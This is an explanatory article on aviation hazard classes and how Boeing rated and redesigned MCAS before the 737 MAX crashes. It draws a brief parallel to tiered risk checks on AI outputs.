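# Hazard misclassification as a way around stricter safety checks: the Boeing 737 MAX and tiered checks on AI outputs

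## What does a hazard class decide?

In safety engineering, hazard misclassification means rating a possible failure as less severe than it would be. The error does the most damage where the depth of checking depends on the rating, because a lower rating then leads to a lighter review. In civil aviation, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new airliner must show the regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the more harm a system failure would do, the less likely it is. Its engineers first rate the harm, and that rating largely determines how much analysis they do and how strictly they develop the software.

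The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) acted on false readings from a single sensor and moved the stabilizer, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail, nose-down without a pilot command. Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction below the top hazard class. Some organisations now handle AI outputs in a similar way, sorting them by risk first and closely examining only those in the upper tiers.

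### Failure conditions and hazard classes

A failure is an event in a part or function, such as a sensor sticking or a wire breaking. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and crew, described without their causes. For example, "the stabilizer moves nose-down without a command" is a failure condition that a bad sensor, a jammed switch or a software mistake could each cause. Because the description leaves out the cause, engineers can assess how bad the movement would be before anyone has decided which sensors and computers will control the stabilizer.

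The hazard class is the severity rating that engineers give to a failure condition. There are four classes, plus a category for conditions with no effect on safety. The effects and probabilities in the table come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way, but not the only way, to comply with 14 CFR 25.1309, the US rule on aircraft systems. The letters are development assurance levels from the industry standards that the FAA recognises, mainly SAE ARP 4754 for aircraft systems and RTCA DO-178 for software.

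| Hazard class | Typical effects | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level | May a single failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers; no added work for the pilots | No requirement | E | Yes |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; slightly more work for the pilots; physical discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) | D | Yes |
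| Major | Significantly smaller margins; significantly more work for the pilots; physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | Yes, within the allowed probability |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; pilots so overloaded that no one can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the pilots | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | Yes, within the allowed probability |
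| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities (two are enough), usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | No |

Engineers calculate the probability as an average over the whole life of an airplane type, dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur on all airplanes of that type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. Suppose 1,000 airplanes each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A major condition that just meets its limit would occur about 600 times in the life of that fleet, a hazardous one about 6 times, and a catastrophic one 0.06 times, meaning the catastrophic condition would probably never occur. Each step up in severity from minor cuts the allowed frequency by a factor of 100. Because failure rates are uncertain, the FAA can still accept a calculated probability up to two or three times the limit.

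Such numbers suit parts that wear out or break at a known rate, but design mistakes in software have no such rate. The FAA conceded in the previous edition of the circular, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), that it is not feasible to count the errors left in a program after testing. Regulators therefore control how people write and verify the software, and the development assurance level sets how rigorous that work must be, from A (strictest) to E. Stricter levels require more evidence and more verification by someone other than the author. The hazard class determines the level, so moving a function from catastrophic to major also moves it from level A to level C, which requires less independent checking of the code.

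The class also determines how much analysis the manufacturer must do. The 1988 circular was in force until 2024, so it applied while Boeing designed and certified the MAX. For a minor condition, the manufacturer usually only had to show that the system was physically and functionally isolated from others. For a major condition, experienced judgement, an appraisal of the design and a comparison with similar systems already in service were often enough. If the system had redundant channels, engineers showed that each channel was reliable and isolated from the others.

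The 1988 edition of the circular had no hazardous class. It split the major class into two degrees, and the upper one, "severe major", corresponds closely to the current hazardous class. The FAA accepted qualitative analysis for ordinary major conditions but also expected quantitative analysis, where appropriate, for severe major ones. For catastrophic conditions it called for a "very thorough safety assessment", usually including quantitative analysis. Much of the practical difference between a lighter and a heavier review therefore depended on whether a condition was classed as major or severe major.

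### The order of the work

The functional hazard assessment comes first. For each function of the aircraft, engineers ask what would happen if it failed to work or worked when it should not, and they assign a class to each resulting failure condition. They do this early, based on the function alone. The FAA's current circular describes the assessment as an exercise about operational vulnerabilities, without detailed analysis of how the system will be built. The conditions and their classes then set the design's safety targets and development assurance levels.

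Once a design exists, engineers analyze it in two ways. For a failure modes and effects analysis, they work from the bottom up, tracing how each way a component can fail would affect the system and the airplane. For a fault tree, they work from the top down, starting with one failure condition from the hazard assessment and setting out every combination of failures that could produce it. They assign failure rates to the lowest branches, often taken from the component analysis, and calculate how often that condition would occur.

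The system safety assessment closes the sequence. It is the document in which the manufacturer shows that the finished design meets the requirements its hazard classes impose. (In its final rule *System Safety Assessments*, the FAA (2024) applies the same name to the whole structured process of finding the risks and showing that the systems meet their requirements.)

The hazard class can decide whether the same design passes or fails, as an invented example shows. Suppose a function reads one sensor, which gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If engineers class the resulting failure condition as major, the fault tree's result of 10⁻⁵ meets the limit of 10⁻⁵ and the design passes. If they class it as hazardous, the design misses its limit by a factor of 100 and they have to add something, most obviously a second sensor and a comparison between the two.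 If the sensors are independent and both work at take-off, the chance that both fail in a one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ times 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which would meet even the catastrophic limit. If the engineers had classed the condition as catastrophic, they could not have used a single sensor at all, however reliable it was.

### Two severity steps in US law, three in Europe

The four-class table was not yet US law when the FAA certified the MAX. The US text of 14 CFR 25.1309(b) still followed criteria from 1970 and had two levels. A failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable". Any other condition that would reduce the capability of the airplane, or the crew's ability to cope with adverse operating conditions, had to be "improbable", however serious it was.

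The European text required catastrophic conditions to be extremely improbable and not to result from a single failure; hazardous conditions had to be extremely remote, and major conditions remote. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted this version in October 2003 on the recommendation of a joint working group. The FAA had set up the group's parent committee but did not align its own rule with the European text until 2024.

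The difference mattered less than the wording suggests. The FAA's 1988 guidance already recommended smaller probabilities for the worse major conditions than for the milder ones, though it left each figure to early agreement between the applicant and the certification office. Under the same guidance, a condition arising from a single failure could not, in general, count as extremely improbable. A separate US rule on flight controls, 25.671(c), required the airplane to remain capable of safe flight and landing after any single failure in the control system other than a jam, without exceptional piloting skill or strength. According to an encyclopedia entry, *AC 25.1309-1*, the FAA and EASA both accepted manufacturers' proposals to use an unreleased 2002 draft of the newer guidance, but the entry is a thin source and does not connect the practice with the MAX.

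Boeing also sought European approval for the MAX. The FAA explains in its 2024 rule that an applicant seeking both approvals must meet both the US and European rules where they differ, or obtain an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety. Boeing therefore also faced the European ban on single failures, but that ban applied only to failure conditions that engineers had classed as catastrophic.

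### A judgement made early

Engineers assign a hazard class by judgment rather than measurement. In 1988 the FAA wrote that identifying and classifying failure conditions is "necessarily qualitative", whereas the later estimate of their probability may be a calculation. The applicant's own engineers classified the conditions, then sought early agreement from the FAA office in charge. The FAA's role at this stage was to accept or reject their rating.

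Much of the judgement is about how pilots will respond. The same malfunction may be a nuisance if the crew recognises it and switches the system off, and fatal if they do not. Under the 1988 circular, a manufacturer could assume the correct response in its analysis if pilots could deal with the condition in the time available, without neglecting other safety tasks and without exceptional skill or strength. The FAA did not ask how often crews would get it wrong, because it considered the probability of crew error impossible to quantify, a view it still held in 2024. Engineers therefore tend to treat the pilots' response as a yes or a no, and once they judge that the crew will notice the problem and can cope, they may assume the crew will correct it.

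That convention has a large numerical effect. Engineers might class the earlier malfunction, which occurs once in 100,000 hours, as major because they expect pilots to counter it. If one crew in a hundred failed to do so and lost the airplane, the loss rate would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times what the rule allows for a catastrophe. The fault tree would not show this, because it ends at the malfunction and engineers already assumed the pilots' success when they chose the class.

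Assumptions about the flight affect the class in the same way. Engineers have to consider what would make a failure condition less severe, such as another system that does the same job, and what would make it worse, such as bad weather or an unrelated fault already occupying the crew. In the current circular, the FAA warns that conditions that are minor or major individually may be hazardous or catastrophic together. One fault that sets off several alarms at once can overwhelm pilots who could have handled any one of them alone. The FAA now also notes that when the effects are complex, engineers may need to validate the class with tests or simulation.

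The 1988 guidance gave manufacturers one incentive towards caution, since they did not have to run tests to verify a condition that they assumed to be catastrophic. But that classification later required redundancy, analysis and stricter software development, which may well be a greater burden than a few simulator sessions for a designer on a schedule.

The later steps inherit the hazard class because none of them is meant to check it. The failure modes analysis can reveal an unforeseen effect, and an alert engineer will then revise the hazard assessment. A fault tree calculates only how often a condition will occur. The system safety assessment compares that frequency with a limit set by the class. If the class is too low, each of these documents can be complete and correctly calculated while the aircraft is unsafe. The FAA advises manufacturers to update the functional hazard assessment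 as the design develops, and this is the main opportunity in the sequence to correct a bad rating.

### Three kinds of down-classification

Down-classification means giving something a lower hazard class or tier than its real effects warrant, by mistake or for convenience. It doesn't include lowering the class after a real improvement. For example, if engineers limit how far a function can move a control surface, they reduce the harm it can do, so its rating should drop too.

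The people who rate a condition can honestly underestimate its severity because they believe assumptions that are wrong. For example, they may expect pilots to recognise a malfunction within seconds because pilots did so in a simulator, where the malfunction occurred alone and the crew was expecting it. Better evidence corrects the rating if someone gathers it before the design is fixed.

A hazard rating can also go out of date. It was right for the design the engineers assessed, but then someone gave the function more authority, let it operate in a wider range of flight conditions, or removed an input that used to restrain it. This can happen without anyone misjudging anything. The fault is in change control, because the alteration did not trigger a new assessment and the old class passed into documents that describe a different system.

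In the remaining case, someone chooses a rating for its consequences. They know what a higher class would require, perhaps a second sensor or months of extra analysis, and they settle on assumptions that avoid it. More simulator time is a weak remedy because the same person may decide what to simulate. A rule that reopens the assessment after a change is also weak if that person decides what counts as a change. It helps if someone who gains nothing from a lower rating makes or reviews the rating.

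The three look much alike in the documentation, since each leaves a low hazard class with a plausible rationale. Investigators can tell them apart only by finding out what the raters knew and when. The three also overlap in practice. A team may underestimate a hazard in good faith, later learn that it is more serious, and keep the low rating because raising it has become expensive.

### The same order of work for AI outputs

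A gate is a check that an AI output must pass before it takes effect, such as before a code change goes live or a payment leaves an account. In a tiered gate, a sorter first assigns each output to a tier. The sorter may be a person, a written rule or another model. Only the upper tiers get the full check, such as a machine-checked proof or independent expert review. As in aviation, the severity rating comes before the close examination, so an output wrongly placed in a low tier never gets the check that could have exposed the mistake. Aircraft engineers rate a failure condition once for a whole design and have months to reconsider, while a sorter may have to rate thousands of outputs in a day.

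## How was an MCAS malfunction rated, and why did the rating survive a redesign?

Boeing added MCAS to correct how the MAX handled in extreme manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly. In 2011, facing a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new airplane. The 737 sat too low for them. Engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward on the wing. This changed how the airplane behaved at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

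Test pilots noticed the change in the wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot tightens a turn at high speed until the angle of attack is high. The FAA requires the force on the control column to change smoothly, but the pilots felt the resistance slacken. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* on the first crash, by Indonesia's transport accident investigator (KNKT, 2019), gives two reasons for MCAS. US rules did not allow the column to get lighter as the airplane approached a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to feel so much like the NG that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

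### How MCAS worked

Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the rear edge of the stabilizer. If they have to keep pulling or pushing to hold the nose where they want it, they trim the airplane by pressing switches on the control wheel, and a motor tilts the whole stabilizer until the force disappears. MCAS tilted the stabilizer without a pilot's command.

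*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the version of MCAS that Boeing delivered. MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed. It then tilted the stabilizer nose-down, and once the angle fell below the threshold it moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the measured angle was still above the threshold five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

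Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS read only one of them on each flight and switched to the other for the next.

With a working sensor this cycle ended by itself, because lowering the nose lowered the angle. If the sensor was stuck at a high value, the reading stayed high however far the nose dropped, so the cycle could continue. Trimming, the pilots' natural remedy, reset MCAS each time and let it act again. KNKT lists three ways the pilots could counter MCAS. They could trim fully back after every movement, stop using the trim switches so that MCAS did not reset, or turn off the stabilizer motor with two cutout switches and trim by hand with a wheel. If they trimmed back only part of each movement, the rest accumulated. For example, if MCAS moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots took back 2 degrees, the stabilizer would be 2.5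 degrees out of place after five rounds, the same as one whole uncorrected activation.

### The two accidents

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started during take-off, and the captain's instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the stabilizer nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew lowered the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. When they raised them, MCAS acted more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots countered nearly all of these movements but only partly corrected the last few. KNKT found a recorded column force of 103 pounds late in the flight, while the certification rules allow 75 pounds, with two hands and for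 a short time. All 189 people on board died.

Another crew had faced the same fault on the airplane's previous flight. They used the cutout switches and landed safely, but according to KNKT they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS acted for nine seconds, and the captain corrected part of the movement. He fully countered the next one, but the airplane was still out of trim. The crew then used the cutout switches, as the FAA had instructed after the first crash, and had to keep pulling on the column because the nose was still heavy. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief trim inputs, which suggests the pilots had turned the motor back on. MCAS acted once more and the airplane dived, killing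 all 157 people on board.

Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash and concluded that MCAS alone would not have caused it.

### The rating and the tests behind it

Boeing's functional hazard assessment classed failures differently across the airplane's flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly. In the normal envelope, which covers ordinary service, Boeing classed it as major if MCAS moved the stabilizer to its limit without cause, or moved it for the equivalent of three seconds. In a wind-up turn, part of the wider operational envelope, Boeing's engineers classed an uncommanded stabilizer movement as hazardous.

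The malfunction's "major" rating meant that less analysis was required. According to KNKT, Boeing did no specific fault tree analysis for uncommanded MCAS operation because only hazardous and catastrophic conditions required a fault tree or a failure modes and effects analysis. In KNKT's view, a failure modes and effects analysis would have revealed that one faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

Boeing based the classes on tests in an engineering simulator with a moving cockpit. Engineers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have, and test pilots recovered. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. They could hold the airplane with the elevator alone. Boeing told the NTSB in 2019 that it had rated the condition major for three reasons: pilots would readily notice the movement, they could return to level flight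 with the column or the trim switches, and if the movement continued they would treat it as a runaway stabilizer. Pilots memorize the response to a runaway stabilizer, a known failure in which the trim motor does not stop.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond quickly, in three seconds according to KNKT or four according to the House Committee. Both figures seem to come from FAA guidance for testing automatic flight systems, under which testers allow at least one second for a pilot to notice a fault and at least three more before the pilot starts to recover. Boeing used these minimum test delays to predict how airline crews would behave. In passages that the House Committee quotes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, or JATR (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported that it found no studies to support the guidance and that pilots in past accidents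 had sometimes taken much longer.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would promptly pull back on the column and use the trim switches. On the accident flight, the Lion Air captain pulled back less than two seconds after MCAS first acted, well within the assumed time. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had finished its 10-second movement, and he took eight seconds to trim after the next one. KNKT considers the delay in trimming understandable, because the pilots were responding to the force on the column and pulling harder seemed to deal with it.

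### What the tests left out

Boeing told the NTSB that the simulator tests examined how pilots respond to uncommanded MCAS operation, whatever the cause. The engineers therefore simulated the stabilizer's movement but not the false sensor reading behind it. On all three flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the two sets of airspeed and altitude instruments disagreed, and the Ethiopian crew received a general caution alert as well. An ordinary runaway stabilizer does not cause these warnings. The airline pilots had several problems to solve instead of the one the test pilots faced, and most of the warnings suggested a problem with the instruments.

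Rating the malfunction separately from its cause became a weakness once MCAS had been designed, because the most likely cause also made the malfunction harder to recognise. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure whenever they assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly.

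The tests also left out repeated activation. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed it during development and judged it no worse than a single activation, reasoning that pilots would trim out each movement before the next. That would hold for a crew that trimmed fully back every time, but otherwise the limit on a single movement offered little protection. *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (Satcom Guru, 2019), a post on an aviation blog, argues that repeated activation in effect gave a faulty MCAS unlimited authority over the stabilizer, and its author could not understand why Boeing had not rated it hazardous. The House Committee cites accident investigators who found in a simulator that the column was too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

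### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing had evidence against its assumption about response time from the start of the program. In 2012, two of its test pilots faced a stabilizer runaway during a wind-up turn in the simulator. One, helped by good teamwork in the cockpit, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to reach the cutout switch and found the condition "catastrophic" because the airplane was by then going too fast for him to control its speed.

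An engineer described the results to colleagues in an email on 1 November 2012 and asked which class was right. He wrote that hazardous might be appropriate if training would make pilots quick enough, but that perhaps Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" if some pilots would not recognise the problem in time.

Boeing kept the hazardous rating for the wind-up turn. It then recorded the slow pilot's result in its coordination sheets, internal documents that set out the requirements for MCAS. In six revisions between July 2015 and June 2018, Boeing listed a typical reaction time of about four seconds and noted that a reaction slower than 10 seconds had proved catastrophic. The MAX was already carrying passengers when Boeing issued the last revision. At least four of Boeing's authorized representatives, the employees who make certification findings for the FAA, prepared, reviewed, approved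 or received the sheets. Boeing told the House Committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

The result is limited evidence because it came from one pilot in an extreme manoeuvre, and because the test was harsher than a single activation of the original MCAS could have been. The stabilizer in the test kept moving until the pilot stopped it, whereas MCAS as first designed stopped itself at 0.6 degrees. According to KNKT, MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so 10 seconds of movement at that rate would come to 2.7 degrees.

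It deserved more attention, though, as evidence about pilots. The hazardous rating depended on crews recognising the failure in about four seconds, and one of the two professional test pilots had taken more than twice as long. Two pilots are too few to show how long most crews need, so the obvious next step was to test more, preferably airline pilots who did not expect the failure. The coordination sheets also made the rating conditional on training and teamwork. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed.

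### Could a single sensor meet the limits?

Critics of Boeing often claim that a hazardous rating would have forced the company to use a second sensor, but that depends on how often a sensor gives a false reading. Published counts of angle-of-attack sensor problems do not include flight hours, so the rates here are illustrative.

KNKT counted 25 cases over 17 years in which a 737's stick shaker went off during or shortly after take-off. If an average of 5,000 of these airplanes were in service, each flying 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flew about 255 million hours, which gives a rate of about one case in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. This probably underestimates sensor failures, since it leaves out faults later in the flight and faults that did not set off the stick shaker. The House Committee cites a CNN search of an FAA database that found 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had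 failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. The pessimistic end of the range used here is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one false reading in 100,000 hours.

| Hazard class in the normal envelope | Limit per flight hour | One sensor, false once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷) | One sensor, false once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Passes easily | Just passes |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Just passes | Misses by a factor of 100 |
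| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Misses by a factor of 100, and a single failure may not cause it | Misses by a factor of 10,000, and a single failure may not cause it |

A single sensor was acceptable under a major rating anywhere in this range, so Boeing's rating gave its engineers no numerical reason to change the design. A hazardous rating would have ruled out a single sensor over most of the range. At one false reading in a million hours, the design would have missed the limit by a factor of 10, well over the factor of two or three that the FAA may tolerate. With a good enough sensor, the single-sensor design could still have passed.

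Engineers could have responded to a hazardous rating in other ways. They could have limited MCAS to acting once, or let the pilot override it by pulling on the column, and then argued that the milder effect deserved only a major rating. They might have argued that MCAS works only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, a small part of most flights. That argument is weaker, because a sensor that fails on the ground or during take-off is still faulty when the crew raises the flaps.

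A more direct objection to the claim is that Boeing found the malfunction hazardous in a wind-up turn and still used one sensor. This is probably because the hazardous condition requires a false reading during a rare manoeuvre. If an airplane spends one hour in 1,000 in such manoeuvres, then even with the pessimistic rate of false readings, the combined probability is 10⁻⁵ times 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁸, which is a tenth of the limit for a hazardous condition.

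The engineer's question in 2012 mattered because only a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a single sensor altogether. The House Committee criticizes the single sensor by citing an FAA passage that forbids single failures with catastrophic results. But the passage comes from a circular for small airplanes, and Boeing had not rated the MCAS malfunction catastrophic.

KNKT describes how Boeing analysed angle-of-attack failures elsewhere in the airplane, in the air data system, which supplies speed and altitude. Boeing considered the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other. It judged the combination potentially catastrophic until the crew recognised it, but so unlikely that the design complied. An MCAS malfunction required only one of those two failures, which at the pessimistic rate is 100,000 times more likely than both in the same hour.

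### The redesign of March 2016

As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It also needed readings of both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, which measures how hard the airplane is turning or pulling up. A faulty sensor alone would therefore not have activated it in ordinary level flight.

Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the program's leaders approved a version of MCAS that worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The NTSB's account of the delivered version includes no g-force condition.

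At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS's original 0.6-degree movement took about 2.2 seconds, so it would have finished before a pilot who needed three seconds began to react. A 2.5-degree movement takes a little over nine seconds, which matches the nine- and ten-second movements on the accident flights.

The larger number makes physical sense because the force on a tail surface grows roughly with the square of the speed. At half the speed, the stabilizer has to tilt about four times as far to have the same effect, and 2.5 degrees is about four times 0.6 degrees. A single activation of the new MCAS at low speed was therefore not necessarily more violent than one of the old MCAS at high speed.

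According to KNKT, Boeing kept the rating by arguing that high speed was the critical case, because test pilots had rated the malfunction more severe there than at low speed. At high speed, neither the airplane's aerodynamics nor the limit on MCAS had changed much since the earlier tests, so Boeing considered those results and the overall class still valid. Boeing also decided that the three-second movement needed no low-speed simulation, because three seconds would not take the stabilizer to its new limit.

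KNKT gives conflicting accounts of what Boeing tested after the redesign. In one place it reports that pilots tried the full low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it minor. Elsewhere it states that Boeing simulated the movement only up to 0.6 degrees, not the full 2.5. The NTSB supports the first account, writing that pilots re-evaluated MCAS in the moving simulator after the change and that the hazard class stayed the same. The disagreement matters less because no one claims that Boeing tested the new version with a false sensor reading and the resulting alerts, or with repeated activations.

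Boeing's argument holds if the worst case is a single, uncomplicated activation that the crew corrects. But Boeing had compared how violent the malfunction would be in the old and new versions, and the redesign also made it more likely and harder to handle. The original MCAS could activate only in conditions that airline flights hardly ever meet. After the redesign, one bad sensor could trigger it minutes after take-off, when pilots often fly by hand close to the ground, as happened in both accidents. Each uncorrected activation also left the stabilizer about four times as far out of place as before.

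Boeing updated only some of its documents. The revision of the coordination sheet dated 30 March 2016, the day of the approval, gave the new limit of 2.5 degrees and repeated the 10-second finding almost word for word. The certification plans and some documents sent to the FAA, including a preliminary safety assessment, did not describe the extension to low speed, according to JATR findings quoted by the House Committee. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that the certification plans would have to be updated after such a change. JATR asked whether poor communication helped explain why no one dealt with the consequences as MCAS grew from "a relatively benign system" into "a much more aggressive" one.

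Boeing disputes that it kept the change from the regulator. It told the House Committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff had observed the new version in flight tests. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in the information it had received but no breach of the rules. Both accounts can be true, since some FAA staff could have known about the change while the safety review relied on documents that described the old system. Since 2013, Boeing had planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. In the final months of certification, the FAA handed approval of the relevant safety assessments to Boeing's own staff.

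### The tanker's version of MCAS

Boeing had already built an MCAS with stronger protections for the KC-46A Pegasus, a US Air Force refuelling tanker developed from the 767 airliner. The House Committee, relying on an Air Force factsheet and press reports, describes four differences from the MAX's version. The tanker's MCAS uses at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation, and has limited power to push the nose down. Pilots can also switch it off by pulling back on the column, whereas on the MAX they had to carry out the runaway stabilizer procedure.

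The comparison weakens any suggestion that the protections were impractical. Every MAX already had two sensors, and after the crashes Boeing changed the software to give its MCAS similar protections. Both sensors must now agree, a false reading can cause only one activation, and the pilots can always overpower MCAS with the column. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the MAX's safety problems. The comparison does not show that Boeing misrated the MAX's version, however, because the two airplanes fly different missions and their engineers may have started from different requirements.

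### The engineers' questions

People inside Boeing asked about both weaknesses before the MAX entered service. On 17 December 2015, an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or had some check. It had none, and Boeing certified MCAS with the single sensor.

On 13 June 2016, less than three months after the redesign, a test pilot flying at low speed found that MCAS kept undoing his trim. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor studied the flight data and saw that the "ratchiness" of MCAS made the airplane oscillate. He recommended entering the problem in Boeing's defect-tracking system, and one of the test pilots did.

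Two days later an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so on the accident flights. MCAS read only one sensor, so it had no second reading for comparison and could reject only signals that were recognisably invalid. It acted on a reading of 74.5 degrees.

Another engineer then asked whether the pilot's trouble with the trim was a safety issue or only a certification issue. The reply on 20 June was that it was probably not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is quite close to what later happened on Lion Air flight 610.

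A review meeting on 22 June settled these questions. Participants agreed to raise the angle at which MCAS would trigger, so that it would interfere less with trimming in the test manoeuvre. They called this an easy fix and saw "no real requirement violation", although Boeing's own requirements said that MCAS must have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". They also discussed a sensor that falsely read high, and concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would be reacting to the fault as well, that MCAS was small in comparison, and that Boeing did not need to redesign it.

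Boeing later defended the decision to the House Committee as the collective judgement of technical experts and pilots, who expected crews to manage the problem with familiar techniques. But the participants in the meeting took the stick shaker as a reason not to worry about MCAS, although it was one of the alerts that would make an MCAS malfunction harder to recognise. The simulator tests had left out that combination, so no test result could have shown them their mistake. They decided that the changes were too small to need further flight testing. In December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for considering repeated activation no worse than a single one were recorded in the email summary of that meeting and were "not documented in formal certification" records.

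## Who could have corrected the rating?

By late June 2016 Boeing's engineers had treated their questions about MCAS as settled, and the malfunction was still rated major. Before the airplane entered service, Boeing's authorized representatives could still have refused to approve the documents that relied on that rating, and the FAA could have rejected it.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

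A manufacturer has to show that its airplane complies with the rules, and someone acting for the FAA then has to find that it does. US law allows the FAA to delegate that finding to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. The FAA created its current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005 and fully implemented it in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorizes a company, which forms a unit of its own employees to do the FAA's work. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 authorized representatives, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

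Under ODA, Boeing chose, paid and supervised these representatives. Its managers and advisers relayed information between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of enquiries the specialists had to answer. The House Committee reports that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only with technical questions about a documented method of showing compliance. Some of their predecessors, called designated engineering representatives, were also company employees, but the FAA appointed each of them and gave them a regular contact in the agency. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that engineers in the old one expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had disappeared.

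The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) counted 45 employees in the FAA's Boeing office, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Another count gives 42 employees and 23 engineers. By either count, there were more than 60 authorized representatives for each FAA engineer, and the FAA engineers also did certification work themselves. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing airplane program, some of them new engineers with little experience of airworthiness.

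### How the FAA chose what to examine

With so few people, the FAA had to be selective. Its acting administrator told Congress in 2019 that ODA lets the agency delegate well-understood or low-risk designs and stay directly involved in higher-risk ones, such as those that are safety-critical or "new and novel". But the FAA must choose before it has examined a feature closely, so it depends on the manufacturer's description. In deciding how closely to examine MCAS, it relied mainly on Boeing to learn how dangerous and how new the system was.

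The evidence is stronger for novelty than for severity. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as part of speed trim because they expected that emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved the plan. The employees also agreed to keep their presentation to the European regulator consistent with the plan, so both regulators would start from the same description.

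The DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), the watchdog of the FAA's parent department, reported in a timeline of the certification that Boeing gave the FAA limited information about MCAS in its early briefings and presented it as a change to speed trim that would activate only under limited conditions. FAA engineers therefore did not review or discuss it in more detail. According to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*, they concentrated on areas they considered high-risk, including the larger engines and changes to the landing gear.

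Investigators blame this mainly on Boeing's description of MCAS rather than on the "major" rating itself, but the two are hard to separate. A system that activates only in rare conditions seems less important and less dangerous, and Boeing could hardly have presented MCAS as a minor extension of speed trim if it had rated a malfunction in ordinary flight as catastrophic.

The rules for updating an existing airplane also narrowed the certification review. Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of the 737, so it had to show compliance only for the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the angle-of-attack sensors fell into neither category because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. The sensors did affect MCAS, but the certification review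 did not cover that effect. Members of the technical review team recommended that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change".

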